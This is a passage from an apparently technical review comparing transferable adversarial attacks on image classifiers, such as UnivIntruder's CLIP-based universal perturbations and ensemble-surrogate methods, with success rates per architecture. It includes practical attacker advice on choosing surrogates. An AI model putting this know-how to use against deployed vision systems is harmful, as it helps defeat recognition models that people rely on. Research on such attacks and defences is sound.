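One CLIP model therefore beat this ensemble by a wide margin, without access to the dataset its members were trained on. But the ensemble had no transformers, and the two attacks use different surrogates, losses and image transformations. Running UnivIntruder's transformations on a mixed ensemble would separate these effects.

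UnivIntruder's small lead over CGNC comes from the ViT family. On the other families, CGNC averages 73.5% and UnivIntruder 70.7%. UnivIntruder's surrogate is also a ViT, so the shared architecture could explain some of its advantage there. CGNC's results are consistent with this, since replacing its ResNet-50 with CLIP raised success on ViTs from 27.5% to 60.7% but cut it by roughly half or more on every other family. Still, CGNC can fit its perturbation to each image, so coming close to it with one fixed pattern is a strong result.

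"Hen" was also a favourable target. UnivIntruder averaged between 64% and 70% for four of the five classes tried at the larger budget, but only 23% for "Labrador retriever". Weng and colleagues' balanced ensemble of three convolutional networks moved an average of 26.8% of images into the chosen class on held-out networks, across eight classes and with a budget of only 10/255. UnivIntruder averaged 37.2% over the five convolutional families at 16/255, with "hen" as the only target. The two attacks can't be ranked from these figures because the targets differ, but the figures are no evidence that one broad model has overtaken a well-balanced ensemble.

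### Can broad training replace different architectures?

UnivIntruder's transfer from a transformer to convolutional networks suggests that broad training can make up for some of the difference in design. The attack also worked with other models in place of CLIP, averaging 65.0% with ImageBind, which embeds several kinds of data in one space, and 51.5% with SigLIP, another image-text model. However, Xu and colleagues did not run their method on a ViT-B/32 trained only on ImageNet, which would have isolated the effect of broad training. LAION-2B has more than a thousand times as many images as ImageNet, so a single surrogate trained on it relies on far more data and computation than one trained on ImageNet, although someone else has already done that training.

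A pattern made on CLIP can still fail because the target model's design or training differs. For the class "road" in CIFAR-100, UnivIntruder succeeded on 87% to 93% of images against transformers but only 15% to 27% against convolutional networks. The transformers had been pretrained on other data and then trained briefly on CIFAR-100, so this gap too could come from either architecture or training.

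Combining broadly trained models also strengthens the attack. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, pools of CLIP encoders that varied in architecture and training data produced much stronger UAPs than a single encoder did.

A network's training method can matter more than its training data. Zheng and colleagues removed groups of surrogates from their ensemble to see which targets became harder to fool. Among surrogates with the same kind of training, removing one architecture family usually weakened transfer to the other. But removing all the normally trained networks hardly affected transfer to adversarially trained ones, and vice versa. They advise an attacker who can use only a few surrogates to mix the two kinds of training before mixing architectures. They also found that a hybrid such as ConvNeXt can be especially useful in a small ensemble. Despite CLIP's broad training data, UnivIntruder moved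 only 6% to 12% of images into the chosen class on eight adversarially trained ImageNet models.
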